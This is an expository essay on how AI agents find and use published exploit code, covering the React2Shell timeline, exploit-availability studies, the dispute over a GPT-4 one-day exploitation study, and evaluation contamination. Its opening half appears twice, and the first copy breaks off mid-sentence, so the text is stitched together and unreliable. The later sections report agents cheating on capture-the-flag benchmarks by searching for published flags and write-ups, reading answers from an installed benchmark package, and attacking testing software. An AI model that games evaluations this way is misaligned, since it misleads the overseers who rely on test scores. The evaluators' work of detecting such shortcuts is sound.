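# AI agents that search the web for published exploits and vulnerability details

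## What is published about a software flaw, and how an agent can use it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or running commands on the machine. Software makers usually announce these flaws publicly so that users know to update, but attackers read the announcements too. Within days, a description of the flaw, the corrected source code and working attack code may all be on the open web, while many machines still run the old version.

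AI agents can now search the web, read what they find and run code. An agent may therefore be able to find the public record of a flaw and turn it into a working attack, even where the underlying model would decline to write that attack from memory. How much an agent can do depends largely on what the record contains at the time.

A CVE is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws, with an identifying number and a short description. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. A known vulnerability, also called an n-day or one-day, is public but still unpatched on some systems. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines. Attackers who rely on public material mostly operate during this period.

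### One flaw, from private report to attack code

React2Shell, a flaw in the web-development library React, went through most of the usual stages in about a week at the end of 2025. According to the timeline in React's advisory (React, 2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was testing it with hosting companies. The team released the fix and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182 on 3 December, and no advisory or patch had been published before then for an agent to find.

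A CVE entry is deliberately brief. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) explains that one of about 500 authorised bodies reserves a number when it receives a report, then publishes the entry after filling in details such as the affected products, the fixed version and a public reference. An advisory, the vendor's or researcher's own notice of a flaw, its severity and its fix, usually adds more. React's advisory listed the vulnerable and corrected versions and gave the flaw 10.0, the top score on the standard severity scale. It also traced the fault to how a React server decodes certain incoming requests, and warned that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in. This tells an attacker that the flaw is worth pursuing and roughly where to look. The advisory did not show what the malicious request looks like, and React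 said it would give further details only after the fix had been rolled out.

The patch reveals more, because React is open source and anyone could compare the code before and after. *CVE-2025-55182* (Schaumann, 2025), a message sent to a public security mailing list on the day of disclosure, linked directly to the change. But a patch shows which lines changed, and the reader has to work out why. According to the security company Miggo, React's patch ran to about 700 lines and mixed the real fix with many unrelated changes. Researchers investigated suspicious-looking code that turned out to be irrelevant, and many early demonstrations worked only because their creators had faked parts of the server.

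A technical write-up explains the cause of a flaw and how a malicious input leads to the result. A proof of concept is code or steps showing that the flaw can be triggered, which may fall well short of a usable attack. A working exploit uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as running commands or reading protected files. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) held back the full write-up to give people time to patch, and was already warning of bogus proofs of concept in the early hours of 4 December. A real one began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, and Davidson released the original proofs of concept several hours later.

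Attackers moved at about the same speed. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026), a review by a company that tracks exploits, says that VulnCheck's own sensors first detected attacks on React2Shell on 5 December. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. By 31 December, VulnCheck had counted 236 valid public exploits for React2Shell, more than for any earlier flaw.

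The last stage is a ready-made module in a testing tool. Metasploit, an open-source framework for professional testers, packages exploits in a uniform format. Nuclei, a scanner, runs short templates that check whether a server has a given flaw. Users can run a module with very little understanding of the flaw behind it. Such modules are much scarcer than standalone exploit code. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 2,628 exploits in Metasploit and 46,991 in Exploit-DB, a long-running public archive.

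### Why defenders want this material in public

Publishing attack code is harder to justify than publishing advisories, which people need in order to learn of flaws and patch them. According to Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, a proof of concept lets a security team confirm that a scanner's warning is real, helps developers find the faulty code, and shows whether a fix works. GitHub, the code-hosting site where most of this material now sits, once removed exploits for a serious flaw in Microsoft's mail server. After security researchers protested, it changed its policy to allow such code, though it may still take down material when attackers use the site itself to deliver an attack. The reasoning, according to Akhoundali and colleagues, is that criminals already trade exploits privately, so a ban would mostly take them away from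 the people writing defences.

Condon and colleagues found no public or commercial exploit for a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups are known to have used. They also found that 29% of the flaws newly recorded as exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, so the first attackers did not need the entry.

The evidence against publishing exploit code concerns code released before a patch. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, found that when exploit code preceded the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average and organisations took about 10 days longer to patch. This is fairly strong evidence against early release, but it is much less relevant to cases like React2Shell, where the fix came first. The proposed rules for publishing exploit code mostly concern when it is released.

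### How much exploit code there is

Most flaws never get public exploit code, and estimates of the share that do range from about 2.5% to 26%. The standard older figure comes from Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, a study largely from Carnegie Mellon University and its CERT Coordination Center. They followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, or about 4.2%. Later studies have been broader or narrower in scope.

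| Study | What it counted | Flaws covered | Share with public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Exploit code published within a year | 75,807 over six years | 4.1% |
| Akhoundali and colleagues | GitHub repositories that name up to ten CVEs | 332,590, from 1999 to February 2026 | About 2.5% |
| Dang and colleagues | Proof-of-concept reports on 13 platforms | 234,982, up to July 2024 | 21.1% |
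| Condon and colleagues | Proof-of-concept code or exploit details | 40,085 with 2025 numbers | 26% |

The figures differ largely because the teams counted different things. More than half of the reports that Dang and colleagues collected came from the bug trackers of Red Hat and PHP, where developers log faults and the steps that trigger them. Condon and colleagues counted written exploit details as well as code. An agent that can read prose and write code can use all of this material, so the higher figures are probably more relevant here.

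Some types of flaw are also more likely than others to have a public proof of concept. Dang and colleagues found one for 43.8% of code-injection flaws but only 10.3% of out-of-bounds reads, a type of memory error that often does no visible damage by itself. Severe flaws attract more attention than mild ones.

When code does appear, it tends to appear quickly. For the flaws with public exploits in the study by Householder and colleagues, the median time to publication was two days and the mean 91, which points to a large group of very fast releases and a long tail of slow ones. On GitHub, Akhoundali and colleagues found a median lag of six days after CVE publication in both 2023 and 2024, and of one day in 2025. I would not lean too hard on that last number: 

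## What is published about a software flaw, and how an agent can use it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or running commands on the machine. Software makers usually announce these flaws publicly so that users know to update, but attackers read the same announcements. Within days, a description of the flaw, the corrected source code and working attack code may be on the open web, while many machines still run the old version.

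AI agents can now search the web, read what they find and run code. An agent may therefore be able to find what has been published about a software flaw and turn it into a working attack, even if its underlying model would not write that attack from memory. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what is public at the time.

A CVE is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Each entry has an identifying number and a short description. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. A known vulnerability, also called an n-day or one-day, is public but still unpatched on some systems. The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes public and when it reaches users' machines. An attacker who relies on public material mostly attacks systems during this gap.

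### One flaw, from private report to attack code

React2Shell, a flaw in the web-development library React, went through most of the usual stages in about a week at the end of 2025. According to the timeline that React (2025) published with its advisory, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was starting to test it with hosting companies. On 3 December the team released the fix and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. Until then, nobody could have found an advisory or patch by searching the web.

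A CVE entry contains little detail by design. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) describes how one of about 500 authorised bodies reserves a number when it receives a report, then publishes the entry once it has filled in details such as the affected products, the fixed version and a public reference. An advisory, which is the vendor's or researcher's own notice of a flaw, its severity and its fix, usually adds more. React's advisory listed the vulnerable and fixed versions and gave the flaw 10.0, the top score on the standard severity scale. It also traced the fault to how a React server decodes certain incoming requests, and warned that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in. An attacker can learn from this that the flaw is worth exploiting and roughly where to look. The advisory did not show the form of the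 malicious request, and React promised further details only after the fix was rolled out.

The patch reveals more, because React is open source and anyone could compare the code before and after. *CVE-2025-55182* (Schaumann, 2025), a message sent to a public security mailing list on the day of disclosure, linked directly to the change. But a patch shows only which lines changed, and the reader has to work out why. According to the security company Miggo, React's patch was about 700 lines long and mixed the fix with many unrelated changes. Researchers investigated suspicious-looking code that turned out to be unrelated to the flaw, and many early demonstrations worked only because their authors had faked parts of the server.

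A technical write-up explains the cause of a flaw and how a malicious input leads to the result. A proof of concept is code or steps showing that the flaw can be triggered, and it may fall well short of a usable attack. A working exploit uses the flaw to do something the attacker should not be able to do, such as run commands or read protected files. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) held back the full write-up to give people time to patch, and was already warning of bogus proofs of concept in the early hours of 4 December. A real one began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, and Davidson released the original proofs of concept several hours later.

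Attacks on React2Shell soon followed. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026), a review by a company that tracks exploits, records that VulnCheck's sensors detected attacks on 5 December. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. By 31 December, VulnCheck had counted 236 valid public exploits for it, more than for any earlier flaw.

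The last stage is a ready-made module in a testing tool. Metasploit, an open-source framework for professional testers, packages exploits in a uniform format. Nuclei, a scanner, runs short templates that check whether a server has a given flaw. Using a module requires very little understanding of the flaw. Modules are much less common than unpackaged exploit code. Akhoundali and colleagues report 2,628 exploits for Metasploit and 46,991 for Exploit-DB, a long-running public archive.

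### Why defenders want this material in public

Publishing attack code is harder to justify than publishing advisories, since nobody can patch a flaw they have not heard of. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the defensive uses: a proof of concept lets a security team confirm that a scanner's warning is real, helps developers find the faulty code, and shows whether a fix works. GitHub, the code-hosting site that has become the main place for sharing exploits, used to remove some of them. After security researchers complained, it changed its policy to allow such code, though it may still take material down when attackers use the site itself to deliver an attack. According to Akhoundali and colleagues, the reasoning is that attackers already trade exploits privately, so a ban would mainly handicap defenders.

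Condon and colleagues found no public or commercial exploit for a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups are known to have used. They also found that 29% of the flaws newly recorded as exploited in 2025 came under attack on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, so the first attackers did not need the entry.

Other evidence, however, counts against releasing exploit code before a patch exists. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, found that when exploit code preceded the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average and organisations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaws. This finding is much less relevant to a case like React2Shell, where the patch came first. Whether exploit code comes out before or after the patch is a large part of the argument over rules for publishing it.

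### How much exploit code there is

Most flaws never get public exploit code. Estimates of the share that do range from about 2.5% to 26%. The standard older figure comes from *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020). That study, led from Carnegie Mellon University, followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. Later studies have counted exploits more broadly or more narrowly.

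| Study | What it counted | Flaws covered | Share with public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Exploit code published within a year | 75,807 over six years | 4.1% |
| Akhoundali and colleagues | GitHub repositories that name the CVE | 332,590, from 1999 to February 2026 | About 2.5% |
| Dang and colleagues | Proof-of-concept reports on 13 platforms | 234,982, up to July 2024 | 21.1% |
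| Condon and colleagues | Proof-of-concept code or exploit details | 40,085 with 2025 numbers | 26% |

The figures differ largely because the teams counted different things. More than half of the reports that Dang and colleagues collected came from the bug trackers of Red Hat and PHP, where people log faults along with the steps that trigger them. Condon and colleagues counted written exploit details as well as code. An agent that can read prose and write its own code can use all of this material, so the higher figures are probably the better guide for judging agents.

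Coverage also varies by type of flaw. Dang and colleagues found public proofs of concept for 43.8% of code-injection flaws but only 10.3% of out-of-bounds reads, a kind of memory error that often does no visible damage by itself.

When exploit code is published, it tends to appear quickly. Householder and colleagues found that, among flaws with public exploits, the median time to publication was two days. The mean was 91 days because some exploits appeared much later. On GitHub, Akhoundali and colleagues found a median lag of six days after CVE publication in both 2023 and 2024, and of one day in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too low because their data stop in February 2026, too soon to include slow releases for many of that year's flaws. They also did not test whether the code worked, and a worthless repository uploaded within hours lowers the median just as a real exploit would.

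The number of disclosed flaws is rising. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Few flaws are known to be exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published.

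### How much of it works

Much of the published code is poor. Condon and colleagues classified more than 98% of the exploits they tracked in 2025 as proofs of concept. Only 417 new exploits were "weaponized", meaning complete enough to use repeatedly across platforms and versions. Of these, 70% were private or commercial, and nearly all the public ones came from Metasploit.

Some published exploits are fakes. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that VulnCheck's staff reviewed every React2Shell exploit that appeared on GitHub, and by noon on 10 December had accepted 128 and rejected 127. The first wave, between the disclosure and the first real proof of concept a day later, was almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* cites an investigation by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which saw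 many attackers trying public code that does not work in real conditions.

A repository's popularity is a weak guide to its quality. One repository presented as an exploit for the Redis database had 321 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, but Condon and colleagues found only placeholders where the attack should have been. They also found a repository that attached the CVE number of a Linux flaw to a supposed attack on TP-Link routers and referred to an Exploit-DB entry that does not exist. Google's AI-generated search summary repeated the mistake and cited the repository as its source. An agent that relied on that summary would start from the wrong flaw.

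Some repositories are traps whose code infects the machine of anyone who runs it. It is harder to get firm numbers on these. One researcher on the GitHub study checked 200 repositories by hand and found suspicious code in three. GitHub had removed the owners of another five, possibly for malicious code. An agent that downloads and runs code without checking it takes the same risk as a person who does so.

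### What an agent knows, and how it finds out

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a command on a test machine. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model finishes or runs out of time or budget.

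An agent's knowledge of a flaw can come from training, from retrieved text or from its own trial and error. A model whose training data ended in October 2025 could know React well, and the general class of flaw to which React2Shell belongs, but nothing about React2Shell itself. Retrieval means fetching outside text, by web search or from a prepared collection, and placing it in the model's context. It could supply the advisory, the patch and, from 4 December, a real proof of concept. The agent can also learn things that no document contains by trying something on a test copy of the server, reading the error and trying again. Because repeated attempts matter so much, researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts.

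An experiment can easily confuse what an agent found by searching with what the model learned in training. If an agent with a search tool builds an exploit for a flaw from 2021, the search may have contributed nothing, since the model could have seen the exploit in training. One check is to run the same model closed-book, with no search tool or supplied documents. Another is to use flaws disclosed after the training data ended. Who controls the set-up also matters. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the user decides which tools and documents the model gets, and there is no company to monitor use or refuse requests.

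### Locating, reproducing and adapting

People often say that an agent "exploited" a known flaw whether it located published exploit code, reproduced the exploit (got the code to work against the software it was written for), or adapted it to a target that differs in version, configuration or surrounding software.

Published material on a given flaw is often hard to find. Only 18.5% of the 470,921 reports that Dang and colleagues gathered carried a CVE number, and most of the databases allow searches only by that number or by title. More than 11,000 references in the US national vulnerability database pointed to a single site that had shut down. Code for React2Shell was easy to find, but only about half of it was real, and the hard part was identifying which half.

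In the same study, researchers with at least three years' experience in security tried to reproduce 150 publicly reported flaws. Using only the reports, they reproduced 42, or 28%. They then used any other knowledge and tools they liked, which raised the total to 118, or 78.7%. Of the 76 extra successes, 27 came from combining several reports on the same flaw. In another 37 a language model inferred missing details, such as a suitable operating system, and in 9 it diagnosed errors. Most of the remaining failures involved the test environment, for instance because the vulnerable version was no longer available. No group spent the extra time without a language model, so it is unclear how many of those cases needed one. But the results do show that a published proof of concept can need a lot of work before it runs, and that GPT-4o, by now an old model, could already help with that work.

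The last 3 of the 76 needed small adaptations. The original code depended on outdated software, and the model rewrote the code to run without that software. Adapting an exploit to a different product can take more work. React2Shell affected several web frameworks built on React, and according to Condon and colleagues, the requirements for an attack differed between them. Code that works against one framework may fail against another, even though the underlying flaw is the same.

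In the report that Greig covers, Google's analysts suggest that attackers may now be using language models to analyse patches, advisories and proofs of concept, which may be easier than looking for new zero-days. Their example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven, though the example doesn't show what part AI played.

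Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system over what they can achieve with the resources they already have. If an agent finds an exploit that its user would have found with a search engine in the same few minutes, the uplift is close to zero, however well the exploit works.

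## The 2024 GPT-4 study and the dispute over its search tool

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of known vulnerabilities when given their CVE descriptions. The agent could also search the web, and the team reported no runs without search, so it was unclear whether GPT-4 had worked out the attacks itself or found them online. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but anyone who tests an agent with internet access still faces the same uncertainty.

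### The experiment

Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 flaws in open-source software for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Fourteen had CVE entries. The other, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper and involves sending an online shop's database several requests at once. The set covered websites, a Python package and a tool for running containers, which are isolated environments for programs. Eight flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

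The team could use only flaws that it managed to reproduce, which ruled out closed-source software and flaws with missing dependencies or vague descriptions. The remaining flaws were probably also easier than average for an agent to exploit.

Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after 6 November 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned attacks on them in training.

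The agent was simple, with 91 lines of code around the model. It used ReAct, a standard framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Its tools were a web browser, a terminal, a file editor, a code interpreter and web search. The team gave it the CVE description and a detailed prompt, and had it attack copies of the software in an isolated test environment. At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the prompt.

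GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, a pass@5 of 86.7%, but only 40% of individual runs succeeded. The pass@5 figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed than to one whose first failure would set off an alarm. GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws (82%) that postdated its training data, so memory cannot explain most of the result.

The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, scored zero. Two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero, but that comparison means little because the team could not run them on several of the flaws. GPT-4 failed on two flaws. In one case, the agent could not operate the web application's menus. In the other, the team suspected that a description written in Chinese had confused it.

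Fang and colleagues then removed the CVE descriptions, so that GPT-4 had to find each flaw before exploiting it. Its pass@5 fell to 7% (one of 15 flaws). It identified the right flaw in five cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of them. The agent tended to try variations of one type of attack without going back to consider others. The team concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

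Some of that weakness probably came from the agent's design. In a follow-up from the same group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), teams of agents improved on earlier agent designs by up to 4.3 times on 14 real flaws.

A run with GPT-4 cost $3.52 on average, nearly all of it for text that the model read, such as whole web pages and terminal logs. At a 40% success rate, that comes to $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, but they assumed half an hour's work at $50 an hour and did not time any experts. An expert who could download a working exploit and run it in five minutes would cost less than GPT-4.

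### Rohlf's objection

The security researcher Chris Rohlf responded on 21 April 2024 with *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The US national vulnerability database linked to each exploit from the flaw's entry, which was often the first result in a Google search.

Rohlf argued that the agent had probably fetched this material and followed it, since it had a search tool and knew which flaw it was attacking. On this view, GPT-4 was "seamlessly joining existing content and code snippets", which is useful automation but not evidence that it can write an exploit from a description. Rohlf also objected that the team had released no code, prompts or records of the agent's actions, so outsiders could not check which pages it had opened. The team also had not said whether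 the agent could inspect the source code of the software under attack.

Rohlf proposed a fairer test, in which the model would get the description but no way to search, and tried it with GPT-4 on one flaw. GPT-4 failed. The description left out a technical detail that the attack required, but the public proofs of concept included it.

### How well each reading fits the results

Rohlf showed that the agent could have copied most of its exploits, but without the agent's logs nobody can tell how often it did. Some of the exploits may also have been published after the team ran the agent, since several of the flaws were only weeks old when the paper appeared.

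Copying from public exploits also cannot account for every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes came without one that Rohlf could find. One of these was ACIDRain, which has no CVE entry, and GPT-4 could have learned that attack from the 2017 paper. At least one other success remains that neither a known public exploit nor the ACIDRain paper explains.

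The zero scores of the other models are harder to interpret. All of them ran in the same agent framework, and the same exploits were on the web, so a published exploit was not enough for an agent to succeed. But Fang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models were much worse at using tools, and a model that cannot reliably operate a browser will fail at copying an attack as well as at inventing one.

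An agent that has an exploit still has to carry out the attack, which can take many steps. GPT-4 took more than 20 actions in a typical run. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin it took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate the site. For ACIDRain it had to place a test order in the shop, record the details and write code to send requests at the right moment. Dang and colleagues found that people also often struggle to reproduce published exploits, although the flaws in their study had not been screened for reproducibility.

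Rohlf's test is weak evidence for the opposite view. It covered one flaw, and Rohlf does not describe giving GPT-4 a vulnerable machine to experiment on. An agent with such a machine might have found the missing detail by trial and error.

The fall from 87% to 7%, which looks like the strongest evidence that GPT-4 was reasoning from the descriptions, fits Rohlf's account just as well. A CVE description gives the agent the location of the flaw, the kind of mistake that caused it, and something to search for. Without a description, an agent facing an unfamiliar web application has no CVE number to search for, so it loses the published exploit as well as the hint.

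GPT-4 identified five flaws without help but succeeded in exploiting only one of them, even though it could in principle have searched for exploits for all five. Search may have been less useful than Rohlf supposed. Alternatively, the agent may have recognised the right type of attack without connecting it to a particular CVE, in which case a search would have turned up little. Fang and colleagues do not report what the agent searched for, so these five cases do not settle the dispute.

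### A four-way test

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the description and the search tool independently. Fang and colleagues ran half of it.

| | Search available | No search |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description given | 87% (13 of 15) | Not run |
| No description | 7% (1 of 15) | Not run |

Let A be the success rate with both the description and search, B the rate with the description only, C the rate with search only, and D the rate with neither. Fang and colleagues measured A − C, which is 80 percentage points. That difference breaks down as follows:

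A − C = (A − B) + (B − D) − (C − D)

Here A − B is what search adds for an agent that already has the description, B − D is what the description adds without search, and C − D is what search adds without the description. Since C is only 7%, C − D is probably small. The other two differences depend heavily on B, the missing result in the top right of the table.

If GPT-4 had exploited 12 of the 15 flaws with the description but no search, B would be 80%. Search would then have added only about 7 points, and the team's interpretation would be broadly right. If it had exploited 2, B would be 13%, search would have added 73 points, and Rohlf would be right.

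A good version of this experiment would need more than 15 flaws, because with so few, each one moves the score by almost 7 percentage points. It would use only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. To test the agent without search, the researchers would have to cut off its network access, since an agent with a terminal can download web pages without a search tool. When search was available, they would need to record every page the agent opened, to distinguish an agent that read a vendor's advisory and wrote its own attack from one that downloaded a finished exploit.

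Fang and colleagues could have done an easier check with the data they already had, by comparing GPT-4's success on the 11 flaws with public exploits to its success on the 4 without. Four flaws are too few for a firm answer, but failure on all four would have supported Rohlf's position.

Later studies have tested other models while giving them less public material. Examples include CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's *N-days*, which covers exploits built from patches.

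### What search adds in hacking contests

The most direct comparisons of agents with and without search come from capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. These are puzzles from hacking contests in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, or decodes some data, to recover hidden text called the flag. After a contest, participants often publish write-ups that explain the solutions and sometimes include the flag.

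In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an existing agent and ran both versions on 180 challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The agent solved 24.07% of the challenges with search and 12.59% without it. The logs showed 71 attempts to use published answers. In 63 of these the agent looked directly for the flag, and in 8 it worked from a write-up.

The attempts to copy answers may explain most of the improvement. Lee and colleagues tested three models, and their percentages are consistent with 540 pairings of a model with a challenge. On that count, the models would have solved 130 with search and 68 without, a difference of 62. There were 71 attempts to copy an answer, enough to account for the whole gain, though some may have failed.

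That experiment used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all old models now. Stronger models also look up answers when they can, though they seem to depend on them less. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a terminal and web search and ran each on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a widely used CTF benchmark. The first round had no rule against looking up solutions. They then checked every record of the agents' actions with an AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human review.

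The models passed 210 times in that first round. In 78 of those passes (37.1%), the agent had looked for a published solution or searched its own test environment for the flag. Of all cases of this behaviour, 96% involved web search. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges, but only 2 without any sign of a shortcut.

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can inflate scores up to fivefold. Their later rounds suggest that this overstates how much the models needed the answers. They counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the challenge or contest by name, even if it found nothing useful. In the second round, they told the models not to look up solutions. One model's run failed for technical reasons. The other 21 passed 204 times, compared with 205 before, and their passes without any sign of a shortcut rose from 130 to 174. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in the first round,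 11 of them with a shortcut, and 20 in the second, none with a shortcut.

So the models could solve most of these challenges without looking up the answer. Even if all 30 passes that still involved a shortcut depended on it, they would make up about 15% of the total. Each model tried each challenge only once per round, though, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's score by about four challenges. The challenges also date from 2022 to 2024, so models released in 2026 may have seen the solutions in training, which a rule against searching does not prevent.

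To deal with both problems, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests, whose challenges had no published solutions yet. The agents' success rate averaged 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the older challenges. Some of the difference may be because the live challenges were harder.

### Answers that leak through search

Other researchers have found the same problem outside cybersecurity. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the evaluation company Scale AI found that agents with search could locate the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. *Background*, a page from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. That figure presumably applies only to the questions with answers online, since there were so few of them.

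*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) classifies such leaks by how much they reveal. The mildest is a search result whose address contains the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, which steers the agent towards material about the test. More revealing pages reproduce the question and its context, and the most revealing state the answer. A single run can include all three.

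CAISI calls the general problem "solution contamination" to distinguish it from test material in a model's training data. An agent can encounter it even when the test is newer than the model. CAISI's definition covers information beyond both what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real situation the test imitates.

That last condition matters a great deal for known vulnerabilities. A real attacker can download a public exploit for a known flaw, but can't copy a flag from a write-up, because nobody publishes the contents of a victim's files in advance. Downloading an exploit spoils a test of what a model can work out for itself, but removing the exploit makes a test of what an attacker could do with the agent less realistic. Fang and colleagues' 87% is a reasonable measure of what an attacker could do with the agent on their 15 flaws, whether or not it is a good measure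 of what the model can work out for itself.

### How evaluators handle internet access

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document published alongside a model. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's 2025 system card for an agent that could browse the web, focused on capture-the-flag (CTF) results without browsing, to rule out solutions that the agent had looked up. OpenAI also tested the agent without browsing on two simulated networks. Neither ChatGPT agent nor two earlier models could complete the attacks, even with a rough plan. Given part of the code for a solution, all three completed both attacks with high accuracy.

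The last result shows how an offline score can understate the danger, because the models lacked code that a document could supply. OpenAI had designed these networks itself, so a search would probably not have found that code, but it might well have found the code for a known vulnerability with a public exploit. Testing without internet access is a sound way to measure what a model can do from its training and its own experiments, but it underestimates what an attacker who can go online could do.

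OpenAI had taken a different approach in *Deep research*, the system card for an earlier product built to browse widely. It tested the model with and without browsing, began blocking sites that contained answers, and commissioned tests that it never published. It also explained that contamination is easy to recognise when an agent copies a flag from a write-up, but can be harder to recognise when the agent comes across part of a solution by accident, or looks for a solution and finds only write-ups of other challenges.

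OpenAI used the contaminated results as an upper limit when it rated the model's risk. The model stayed below the company's threshold for high cybersecurity risk even when OpenAI counted attempts in which the model might have found the answer online. This is a sensible way to use an inflated score, but only if the score is below the threshold. If it were above, OpenAI would have to find out how much of the score came from looking up answers.

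Developers seem to pay less attention to the problem in more recent system cards. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the documents of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four of these developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) evaluate cybersecurity skills, but none of the four reported checking those results for shortcuts. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a success rate of nearly 100% on Cybench. In its card for Opus 4.7, it excluded runs with shortcuts from the software engineering scores but did not describe the same check for cybersecurity.

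CAISI has chosen partial access. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the centre in late 2025, reported that it had searched its old test records for shortcuts and found that agents had used online solutions in 0.3% of Cybench runs. There were four confirmed cases, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. This rate is not comparable with the 37.1% in the later study. CAISI counted successful lookups as a share of all runs, mostly by older models, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any attempted shortcut as a share of passes and supplied a dedicated search tool.

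CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit an approved list of sites, because it had found in its records that agents made legitimate use of documentation and of a public database of factored numbers, which helps with some cryptography puzzles. The score depends on the list, which can be too short to include reference material that any professional would use, or long enough to let answers through. Package installation can also leak answers. In one run of the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained every flag, and read the answer there.

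CAISI also rewrote its rules for agents on CVE-Bench. It had forbidden them to look up any additional information about a flaw. Agents may now download and study the source code of the vulnerable software, as a human researcher would, but they still may not look up published analyses or exploit code. This setup is much closer to the condition missing from Fang and colleagues' study. But it relies on the agent obeying the rule, so CAISI recommends checking the records and failing any run in which the agent breaks it.

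Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see the most they can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to get around the rules, including by searching for solutions. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures also include other shortcuts, such as attacks on the testing software. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected shortcut has affected the results.

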